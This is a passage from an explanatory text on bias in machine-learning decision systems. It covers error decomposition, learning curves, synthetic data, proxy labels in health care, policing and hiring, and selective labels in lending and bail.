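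The police were using version 5.5 of the program when the current one was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The vendor says its later versions are much less biased, and the Home Office says it has bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a false match.

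### Noise, model bias and variance

A high error rate for a small group does not show that the group needs more cases. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a group's error into three parts. The division relies on a thought experiment in which developers draw many training sets of the same size from the same population and train a model on each.

- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. If two borrowers have identical files and only one repays, no model can be right about both.
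- Model bias is the error that arises where the majority verdict of all these models differs from the best possible prediction, for example because the formula is too simple for the group. This is a narrower notion than biased data.
- Variance is the error that arises because individual models stray from the majority verdict, depending on which cases they happened to learn from. It tends to be larger for groups with few cases.

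The gap between two groups is then the sum of the differences in each part:

gap = (N₁ − N₀) + (B₁ − B₀) + (V₁ − V₀)

Here N, B and V are the average noise, model bias and variance in each group. For yes-or-no predictions, the averages are weighted. For example, variance has a negative weight wherever the majority prediction is wrong, because a model that disagrees with a wrong prediction is right.

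Suppose a model errs on 12% of urban patients and 22% of rural patients. Noise accounts for 8 points of the urban error and 9 of the rural error, model bias for 1 and 3, and variance for 3 and 10. Of the 10-point gap, 7 points come from variance, and more rural cases should reduce them. A more flexible model might remove the 2 points from model bias. The remaining point comes from noise, and only new features could remove it without making predictions worse for someone.

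Developers can estimate variance by retraining the model on random subsets of their data. The other two components of error, bias and noise, are harder to estimate. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that both are defined relative to the best possible model, which developers usually don't have.

### What a learning curve shows

Developers can get around part of this difficulty with a learning curve, which shows how a group's error changes with the number of training cases. Chen and colleagues assume that, once there are enough cases, the curve has the form

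error = α n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of cases from the group, α and β describe how much error more cases can remove and how quickly, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose a bank has 400 farmers and 400 students in its files. Its developers train the model on 100, 200 and 400 cases from each group, fit the curve and extend it. In this example β is ½, so four times as many cases halve the removable part of the error.

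| Cases from the group | Error for farmers | Error for students |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 200 | 24% | 27% |
| 400 | 20% | 25% |
| 1,600 (predicted) | 15% | 22.5% |
| Unlimited (predicted) | 10% | 20% |

Collecting data on more farmers would be worthwhile. Data on more students would help much less, because most of the model's error for students is in δ, which combines noise and model bias. The developers could try a more flexible model for the students, and if that fails, they need better features, such as expected earnings after graduation. The estimate of δ is uncertain when the largest training set is small, because most of the error is then still the part that more data would remove.

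Chen and colleagues applied this method to the Adult income data. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in false negative rates (the share of high earners whom the model missed) shrank by 40%. From their curves, they estimated that gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain with unlimited data. If the reduced dataset that Ceccon and colleagues used still contained enough women, these results are compatible with the small effect they found.

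The remaining gap may partly come from the features, which are the facts recorded about each person. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

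Their study of intensive care shows that a model can be most accurate for a small group. The model predicted deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, 71% of whom were white, and made the fewest errors on Hispanic patients, who were only 3.4% of the total. Some gaps between ethnic groups narrowed as the training set grew. Among cancer patients, error rates still ranged from 12% to 30% across groups, which suggests where to look for more cases or features.

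### Making synthetic cases

When developers cannot find more people from a small group, they sometimes generate artificial records. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) does this by interpolating between real cases. It picks a case from the small group, randomly chooses one of the most similar cases in that group, and creates a new case on the line between the two. If one patient is 60 with a body mass index (BMI) of 32, and a similar patient is 70 with a BMI of 28, the point a quarter of the way from the first to the second is a patient aged 62.5 with a BMI of 31.

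CTGAN (conditional tabular generative adversarial network) trains two neural networks against each other. One generates artificial records and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so the first learns to make records that look real. Users can request records with a particular value, such as "moderate severity", and training samples records with rare values more often than they occur in the data.

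SMOTE and CTGAN can both produce records of people who could not exist. In *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024) give the example of a patient with a high obesity level and a BMI below 18, which means underweight. A clinician would notice the contradiction, but the algorithm has no rule against it. The paper attributes such records to these methods typically treating each variable independently. That explanation does not quite fit SMOTE, which adjusts all the numeric variables together, or CTGAN, which learns from whole records. With SMOTE, a likelier reason is that categories cannot be interpolated. A common variant gives the new case the most frequent category among its neighbours, which may not match its numbers.

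Synthetic records also copy the flaws in the real ones. If raters called 10 of 40 women suitable for a job when 20 were, a generator that reproduces the data faithfully will produce 400 records of women and label about 100 of them suitable. The problem is worse for very small groups. SMOTE could generate a hundred more defendants, all of them reoffenders, from the two widowed Hispanic defendants in the COMPAS data.

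Standard measures do not show this. If the hospital added 350 synthetic patients with moderate severity to its 150 real ones, the group would have a representation rate of 1.0 and pass the minimum of 200. The extra records would give the group more weight in training, which can help if the model had been favouring larger groups, but they would contain no new observations of patients.

### Does more data cure bias?

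More data corrects representation bias if the new cases come from the underrepresented group, their labels are correct and the features are informative about that group. Such cases can be expensive to collect, and developers often gather more records from the same source instead. This makes every group larger, which reduces variance, but it does not change the groups' relative sizes. With 9,000 men and 1,000 women, the algorithm in the blood-test example would still choose the men's cut-off.

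Collecting more data in the same way also fails when people's answers affect whether they are included. Shahbazi and colleagues imagine a postal survey that asks whether people like responding to surveys. Only 10% reply, and 99% of those say yes. If the researchers sent ten times as many forms, they would get ten times as many replies and the same wrong result.

A learning curve cannot reveal wrong labels, because it measures error against the labels in the file. If the raters in the earlier hiring example rated women too low, the curve for women would still fall as the developers added more ratings. Developers therefore need to check some labels against evidence that did not come from the raters before paying for more cases.

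## Labels that measure the wrong thing

Label bias occurs when the labels in the training data differ systematically from the quantity that a decision is about. The risk is common because most labels are proxies for that quantity. For example, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted software to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on the claimant's intent, which is hard to establish, so the label recorded whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) points out that this label also covers honest mistakes. Investigators later found that the system's errors varied with claimants' age and disability.

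An imperfect proxy does not always do harm. Suppose a bank clerk enters the wrong outcome for a random 10% of loans. Borrowers who repay 90% of the time then appear to repay 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and those who repay 60% of the time appear to repay 58%. The rates move towards 50%, but the ranking of borrowers stays the same. If the bank lowers its approval threshold from 80% to 74%, it makes the same decisions as it would with correct records, provided it has enough data to average out the mistakes.

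Label errors are worse when their rate differs by group. Suppose the clerk is careful with group A but records a fifth of group B's repaid loans as defaults, and the features let the model tell the groups apart. A group B borrower with a 90% chance of repaying then gets a score of 0.72, while a group A borrower with an 80% chance gets 0.80. The model ranks the riskier borrower higher, and no single threshold can correct that ranking.

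Such errors can be unintentional. Suresh and Guttag imagine a company that counts mistakes at several factories to measure the quality of work. If managers inspect one factory more often, they record more mistakes there, even if its workers are just as careful.

### Health costs as a label for health needs

The best-documented case of label bias comes from US health care. Many health systems run programmes for patients with complex needs, offering extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

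Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had its features, label and scores, and could link the scores to medical records, access that outside researchers rarely have. Their data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

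At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than white patients, who had 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

The reason was the label, a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients, so an accurate prediction of their costs understated their needs.

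All these patients had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that it may result from obstacles to care such as transport, work and childcare, as well as lower trust in doctors and unequal treatment by them. Average spending would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients had more active conditions than White patients (1.9 against 1.2) and therefore cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540).

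To see how much this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows the size of the gap, but it may not predict the effect of a replacement algorithm, because the simulation used information about how ill each patient turned out to be.

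A second experiment shows what changing the label could achieve. The researchers trained three models the same way on two-thirds of the data, each to predict a different label, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
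|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified patients who were both expensive to treat and ill, and each label was defensible. But the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those identified.

Doctors corrected little of the original algorithm's bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions.

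The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the label with an index that combined health and costs, and changed nothing else, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing data, so it does not show what happened to patients afterwards.

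### How good is the replacement label?

Later work supports the main finding. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same kind of bias in a nationally representative US survey, so it is not limited to one hospital. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compares how easily a model can learn from each group's data under different labels. Among high-risk patients, ease of learning differed clearly between Black and white patients when the label was costs, but not significantly when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, differences remained under every label.

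A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition enters the records only once a doctor has diagnosed it, and people with poor access to care get fewer diagnoses. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this with a model that predicts diabetes from age, ethnicity and body mass index, using a doctor's diagnosis as the label. The model underestimated the risk for every group, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If the same is true of other conditions, the new label for the care programme still understates the needs of Black patients, though probably by less than costs did.

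One could also defend costs as the right label, because the programme was partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the choice was reasonable, but reply that such programmes do not cut costs across the board. They mainly prevent health crises, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. The disagreement is then about the programme's purpose, which no measure of accuracy can settle, because a variable can accurately measure the wrong thing. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argue that reviewers should ask about the purpose first.

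### Arrest as a label for crime

Tools that predict reoffending have a similar problem because they learn from arrests rather than crimes, but the size of the problem is harder to measure. People often expect this to exaggerate the risk for Black defendants, and there is good evidence that it does for drug and traffic offences, where the police decide whom to watch and stop. Some researchers therefore prefer to use arrests for violent crime as the label, because officers have less discretion over those arrests.

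*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police recorded in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The table shows the percentage of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
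| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |

In Tennessee, simple assaults by Black offenders were less likely to lead to an arrest than those by white offenders, the opposite of what many people expect. Much of this gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, which lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders.

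A risk tool trained on arrest records would learn a difference in how often police make arrests as if it were a difference in behaviour. If 40% of released defendants in each city committed one more assault, and police made arrests for about 25% of assaults in Memphis and 55% in Nashville, the records would show about 10% reoffending in Memphis and 22% in Nashville. The error also affects the features, because a defendant's previous arrests understate their previous offences by more in Memphis. Few rapes lead to an arrest, so a tool that predicts arrests may also underestimate the risk from sex offenders.

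These figures do not show how large the error is. The police records contain only crimes that the police know about, and a national survey of victims suggests that people reported only about two in five violent incidents in 2019. Some of those arrested may be innocent. To compare reoffending with rearrest, researchers would also need to follow each offender over time, but the records have no identifiers that would let them do so.

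Fogliato and colleagues tried to isolate the role of race in arrests by adjusting for the circumstances of each crime. Their result depended on which crimes they included. When the victim was white, white offenders were more likely to be arrested than other offenders, but this association was weaker or even reversed when the victim was Black. A single correction factor for each race would therefore be wrong for many defendants.

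The racial mix of violent offenders whom victims describe in surveys roughly matches the mix of people arrested, which suggests that errors in arrest data partly cancel out across the country, though they can still be large in a particular city. Surveys that ask people about their own offending don't rely on police records, but they have mostly covered young people in a few places.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

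Developers often give a model every feature they have, reasoning that useful information improves the predictions and the algorithm will ignore the rest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this reasoning can fail when the label is a proxy. In their main example, two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhoods have similar crime rates, the person in the heavily policed one has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences there produce the same record. That person is therefore less likely to offend again, but may still be more likely to be arrested.

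Suppose a northern and a southern neighbourhood have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in each commit an offence this year. Next year, 60% of these offenders and 40% of the other residents will commit an offence. The police catch 80% of offenders in the north and 40% in the south.

| Neighbourhood and record this year | People | Offend next year | Arrested next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, arrested | 400 | 240 (60%) | 192 (48%) |
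| North, not arrested | 600 | 260 (43%) | 208 (35%) |
| South, arrested | 200 | 120 (60%) | 48 (24%) |
| South, not arrested | 800 | 380 (48%) | 152 (19%) |

A model that predicts arrests from the arrest record alone gives a score of 0.40 to everyone arrested this year and 0.26 to everyone else. If the developers add the neighbourhood, the scores become the percentages in the last column, and the average squared error in predicting arrests falls from 0.206 to 0.198. But the model then ranks a northerner with no arrest (0.35) above a southerner with one (0.24), although the southerner is more likely to offend. The average squared error in predicting actual offending rises from 0.286 to 0.296.

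The theorem covers any true outcome, any proxy and any set of features. It compares a simple model with a fuller one that has extra features, when both predict the average value of the proxy as well as their features allow. The change in average squared error on the true outcome is

error of fuller model − error of simple model = V − 2C

Here V is the variance of the fuller model's scores among people whom the simple model cannot tell apart. C is the covariance between those scores and the true outcome among the same people, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. Both are averages over the whole population. If the extra features change the scores at all, they make predictions worse whenever C is less than half of V, including when C is zero or negative. In the example, V is about 0.008 and C about −0.001, so the error rises by 0.010.

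Developers can use a simpler test when the score changes linearly with a single extra feature. They should leave the feature out if, given the other features, its correlations with the proxy and the truth have opposite signs, or if it has no correlation with the truth.

The result depends on the error being systematic. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features, more information does help, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove. The result also depends on the neighbourhoods having similar crime rates. If the north had much more crime, including the neighbourhood could improve predictions of offending as well as arrests.

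### Two case studies of the theorem

The first case study used 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model predicted rearrest from age and the number of previous arrests, and the fuller one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had really reoffended, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated it. They gave each person a probability of offending, with log-odds

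−1 − age/100 + (previous arrests)/2 + ρZ

where Z is 1 for heavily policed districts and 0 elsewhere, and ρ is the assumed effect of the district. For a 30-year-old with two previous arrests, the probability is 43% outside those districts. Inside them, it is 31% if ρ is −0.5. The simple model was better at ranking people by their simulated offending when ρ was negative, and the fuller one was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. This shows that the choice of features can depend on a number that the arrest data do not contain. It is not evidence about what that number is.

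The second case study is more informative because it has a better measure of the true outcome. It used a synthetic copy of the hospital algorithm's data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the original to protect patients' privacy. Both models predicted future costs. The fuller model used 150 features, including past costs and demographics, while the simple one used only the 128 that described current health. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The simple model found more of these patients at every programme size, and selected more Black patients.

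The fuller model included race, which the commercial algorithm did not use, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from removing past costs. Still, the comparison qualifies some advice from the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* by Obermeyer and others. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes the playbook as telling developers to focus on the target rather than the inputs, because a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs. Changing the label is probably the better remedy when a better label exists. Otherwise, the choice of inputs can still make the bias smaller or larger.

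### Labels made by human judgement

Many labels are somebody's opinion. An employer that wants to predict which applicants would do well in a job cannot observe how the people it rejected would have performed, so developers often use recruiters' ratings or past hiring decisions as labels instead.

Recruiters differ in how strict they are, but this does little harm if applications are assigned to them at random. If one recruiter approves 60% of applicants and another approves 40%, and each reads a random half of every group's applications, the difference affects every group equally. But if the strict recruiter reads all the applications from one college, a model trained on their decisions will learn to rate its graduates lower, even if neither recruiter is prejudiced.

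In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied prejudiced ratings by adding a known amount of prejudice to real ones. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then raised men's scores by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same amount. They trained models on the altered scores, using some structured data and embeddings of the application documents as features, but not the applicant's gender.

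To measure how much of the prejudice the models picked up, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application, with different names, pronouns and similar cues. They derived a formula for the average difference between the two versions' scores:

difference = baseline + 2b × 0.91

The raters' prejudice creates a gap of 2b points between men and women. The models reproduce this gap multiplied by 0.91. This factor is the average difference between the male and female versions of an application in the probability, judged from the embeddings, that the applicant is a man. If the embeddings contained no trace of gender, the factor would be 0 and the models would not reproduce the prejudice. Without added prejudice, the male version scored about 0.6 points lower than the female version, so with b at 1 it would score about 1.2 points higher. With b at 2.5, almost no women were among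 the top 20% of applicants.

With names, pronouns and other obvious cues removed, a model could still predict gender from the documents with an AUC of 0.81, down from 0.996. The researchers had more success when they replaced the embeddings with 396 criteria that admissions staff considered important, such as coursework and work experience, and used language models to score each application on them. These features predicted gender poorly (AUC 0.62), and the models built on them showed almost no difference between the two versions. Those models also selected the most gender-balanced groups, and these groups had the highest original scores.

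This remedy works less well when raters favour one of the criteria. In another test, Isley and colleagues raised the scores of applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The models still treated the male and female versions alike, but the quality of the selected group fell as the bonus grew. The study also covers only one programme and adds prejudice in a simple form. Real raters may be harsh only towards some women or only about some qualities.

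Users of a dataset cannot look for such problems without knowing where its labels came from. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) therefore recommends that dataset creators document who chose the labels and how the labels were produced, and highlight any that relied on individual discretion or on proxies.

### Why tests on the same labels mislead

Developers hold back some cases to test whether a model works on new people, but the labels on those cases come from the same source as the training labels. Raters who undervalue women in the training data also undervalue them in the test data.

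Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are suitable. The raters approve all 50 suitable men but only 30 of the suitable women. One model copies the raters exactly, and another picks exactly the people who are suitable.

| Result | Model that copies the raters | Model that picks everyone suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, using the raters' labels | 100% | 90% |
| False positive rate for women, using the raters' labels | 0% | 29% |
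| False discovery rate for women, using the raters' labels | 0% | 40% |
| Suitable women whom the model really selects | 60% | 100% |

A developer who relied on the raters' labels would choose the first model. Judged by those labels, it makes no errors for either sex, but it rejects 20 suitable women. The only warning sign is that it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, which the developer could attribute to the lower base rate for women in the file.

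The hospital algorithm looked fair when Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with costs, but not when they compared them with illness. In the admissions study, the models that used embeddings predicted the altered scores better than the models that used the 396 criteria, but predicted the original scores worse. Poor test labels can also distort the measured gap between groups. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), on software that outlines structures in medical images, calls this the "Biased Ruler" effect. It compares a model's results on lower-quality and more reliable labels, and finds that the lower-quality labels misrepresented the model's true disparities.

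Coston proposes a test for cases where nobody can observe the truth. Developers name something the model should not be predicting, such as race, and check whether the model predicts acceptable outcomes significantly better than it predicts that. An admissions model passed the test for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive, because the test may miss a real difference. A pass is also limited evidence, because a model that predicts costs much better than it predicts race could pass and still underestimate the needs of Black patients.

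Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest a more direct check, which is to collect the true outcome for a small part of the population when collecting it for everyone is too expensive. A hospital could thoroughly examine a few hundred patients, chosen regardless of their scores or past costs. That may be too few to train a new model, but it could be enough to compare existing ones.

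## Outcomes that were never recorded, and systems that shape their own data

Some outcomes cannot be recorded because an earlier decision prevented them. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans, so nobody can check whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that are recorded only for people whom an earlier decision let through. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) give the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them.

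De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on selective labels estimates how an outcome depends on the features only among people whom a human decision-maker has already selected. This estimate is narrower than the one the model's users have in mind.

### What a stricter standard does to the records

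Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. In each group, loan officers rate 500 applicants as strong and 500 as fair. In both groups, 90% of the strong applicants and 60% of the fair ones would repay if given a loan. The officers approve everyone in group A, but in group B they approve all the strong applicants and only a random half of the fair ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
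|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants approved (of whom repaid) | 500 (450) | 500 (450) |
| Fair applicants approved (of whom repaid) | 500 (300) | 250 (150) |
| Repayment rate in the records | 75% | 80% |
| Repayment rate if everyone had got a loan | 75% | 75% |

If the data leave out the officers' ratings, a model that can tell the groups apart will score group B at 0.80 and group A at 0.75. Past strictness makes group B look better, not worse as many people would expect, because only its safer members are in the data.

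If the data include the ratings, the model learns the correct rates of 90% and 60%, but the bank can still misjudge fairness. Suppose it now plans to approve only strong applicants. In each group, 750 people would repay and 450 of them would get a loan, a true positive rate of 60%. The rate calculated from the records is 60% for group A but 75% for group B (450 out of 600), because the records leave out 150 good borrowers in group B who never got a loan. The plan therefore seems to favour group B, even though the true rates are equal.

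To equalise the two rates in its records, the bank could turn away a fifth of the strong applicants from group B. The recorded rate there would fall to 360 out of 600, or 60%, but the actual rate would be 360 out of 750, or 48%. The bank could instead approve some fair applicants from group A until both recorded rates were 75%, but the actual rates would then be 75% for group A and 60% for group B. Either way, trying to achieve equal opportunity harms the group that the officers had already treated more strictly.

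Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call this residual unfairness. For a model adjusted to have equal true positive rates in the records, they show that

actual gap = Δ(A) − Δ(B)

where Δ is a group's actual true positive rate minus its recorded one. After the first adjustment above, Δ is 0 for group A and −12 points for group B, so the gap is 12 points. Selective labels do not always have this effect. If the officers had approved only half of the fair applicants in group A as well, both recorded rates would have been too high by the same amount, and the errors would have cancelled. Kallus and Zhou prove that the gap appears when past screening distorted one group's records more than the other's across the relevant range of thresholds.

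They also looked for the effect in records of New York's "stop, question and frisk" policy. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find no weapon, then adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every group. To estimate what would happen across the city, they reweighted the stops to match the population of each precinct. The estimated share of innocent people targeted was still 11% for white people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

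These estimates depend on the strong assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resembled everyone else on the remaining features, including the officers' reasons for suspicion. People police did not stop presumably gave them fewer such reasons. The results are therefore better evidence that the adjustment can fail than of how large the gap is.

Past neglect can make a problem look rarer than it is when developers treat a missing outcome as a negative one. In medicine, they often label untested patients as healthy. If 10% of men and 10% of women have a disease, and doctors test 80% of the men who have it but only 50% of the women who have it, the recorded rates are 8% for men and 5% for women. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, warn that a model trained on such labels may recommend tests for women less often.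 They propose replacing these labels with estimates that the algorithm repeatedly improves using each patient's probability of being tested. In simulations, and in hospital data with simulated testing decisions, this narrowed the differences between groups without making the model less accurate overall.

### Why the standard correction can fail

Statisticians usually correct for selection by weighting each recorded case by 1 divided by the probability that such a case would enter the records. In the lending example, a fair applicant from group B had a one-in-two chance of a loan, so each one in the records counts twice. Their 150 repaid loans then count as 300, and the recorded true positive rate of the strong-only plan becomes 450/750, which is correct. To calculate the weights, the bank needs the features of both rejected and approved applicants.

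The method requires everyone to have had some chance of approval. If the officers had rejected every fair applicant from group B, there would be no cases to weight. The model could still score them, but only on the assumption that they resemble people it has data on, such as fair applicants from group A. That assumption is true in this example, but nobody could confirm it from the records.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such gaps are normal when experts make the decisions, because the cases experts find easiest to reject never get a label. Sometimes the law creates the gap, as in New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. The usual tests do not reveal the problem because the test cases have the same gap. In one experiment, the researchers altered records from a child-protection hotline so that call workers were right about every case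 they confidently dismissed. A model trained only on the investigated cases did badly on the dismissed ones, but a test on cases with recorded outcomes did not show this. With the unaltered records, the model mostly agreed with the call workers about the cases they confidently dismissed, so the gap does not always cause this failure. The researchers suggest using the experts' verdict as the missing label when experts agree on a rejection.

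The correction also assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose the officers met the fair applicants from group B and approved the 250 who seemed most reliable, instead of choosing at random. Of these, 200 (80%) repay, so doubling their weight gives an estimate of 80% for all 500. But if the overall rate is 60%, as before, only 100 of the 250 rejected applicants would have repaid. The officers' impressions are not in the file, so the file would look the same if the rejected applicants were as reliable as the approved ones.

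Applicants can cause the same problem. Kallus and Zhou mention borrowers who take a loan elsewhere. If borrowers' other offers depend on their creditworthiness in ways the bank does not record, those who stay are not a representative sample, even of people with the same recorded features.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

When several people make the decisions, their disagreements provide some of the missing information. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so a defendant detained by one judge may closely resemble one released by another.

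Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those released commit an offence before trial. A strict judge releases 50 of another 100, and 6 of those offend. To compare a model with the strict judge, researchers start with the lenient judge's 80 releases, whose outcomes are all known, and have the model choose 30 to detain. If those 30 include 12 of the 16 offenders, 4 of the remaining 50 offended, so the model does better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

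Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and others used this method, called contraction, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail. According to Chen, Li and Mao's *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2025), the bail study found that algorithms can outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. Contraction cannot test a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. Developers can also use it only to compare models, not to train one.

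For training, developers would need the offence rate among all defendants with given features. In the example, if none of the 20 people whom the lenient judge detained would have offended, the rate is 16%. If all of them would have, it is 36%. The strict judge's cases alone would allow anything from 6% to 56%, so the lenient judge's cases are the informative ones. Getting a single number takes further assumptions:

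- Researchers can extend a trend. The offence rate among released defendants was 12% for the judge who released half and 20% for the one who released four-fifths. A straight line through these points reaches about 25% for a judge who releases everyone.
- They can divide the difference in offences by the difference in releases, which gives (16 − 6)/(80 − 50), or 33%. This amounts to assuming that the extra people a lenient judge releases are typical of all defendants.

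If the lenient judge detained only people who were obviously dangerous, both numbers could be too low. Chen, Li and Mao show that the second calculation is correct only if a defendant's risk is unrelated to the unrecorded facts that make their release depend on which judge they get. They consider this assumption too strong for many applications, so they also developed a way to train a model when only the range is available.

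Extrapolation can still help estimate a group's average risk. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the differences between New York City judges to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants. They concluded that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates was disparate impact, meaning that judges released white and Black defendants with the same risk at different rates.

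All of these methods depend on judges receiving similar cases, which does not happen if a court gives its strictest judge the most serious charges. They also assume that the judge affects the outcome only through the decision to release, which is false if, say, one judge orders closer supervision. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that clarifies and improves the methods for such evaluations and applies them in criminal justice.

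### Approving some applicants at random

A bank can avoid most of these assumptions by lending to a few applicants it would normally reject. Suppose it would normally reject 1,000 people a year, and it approves 50 of them at random. If 35 repay, the trial costs the bank €25,000, at the earlier figures of €1,000 earned on a good loan and €4,000 lost on a default. The bank would then estimate that 70% of the applicants it normally rejects would repay, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. That range just includes the break-even rate of 80%, so the bank might need to run the trial again. Estimates for particular groups would require many more loans.

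How long a lender should keep approving doubtful applicants to learn whether they repay depends on how much it values future profits. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) analyses a simplified case in which nothing distinguishes one applicant from another and the lender updates its estimate of their repayment rate after each loan. If later profits count for less than present ones, the lender should start out lenient and become stricter as results accumulate. Once the estimate falls too low, the lender stops lending and gets no new outcomes, so it never starts again, even if the early defaults were bad luck. If the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, the best policy always leaves some chance of approval.

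Random approval can also make the model unstable. An applicant approved with a probability of 2% counts fifty times in the weighted data, so a few such cases can change the whole model. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) report in *Don't Throw It Away!* that with an earlier method of this kind, the same person could get very different decisions depending on when the decision was made or which random values training had started from. They made the process more stable by also learning from the features of rejected applicants. Their method assumes that the quality that actually matters for the decision has the same distribution in every group, an assumption that Friedler and colleagues called "we're all equal".

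When borrowers in the trial default, the bank loses money and the borrowers end up with damaged credit records. The equivalent in bail would be to release some people whom judges consider dangerous, who could then harm others.

### How a feedback loop works

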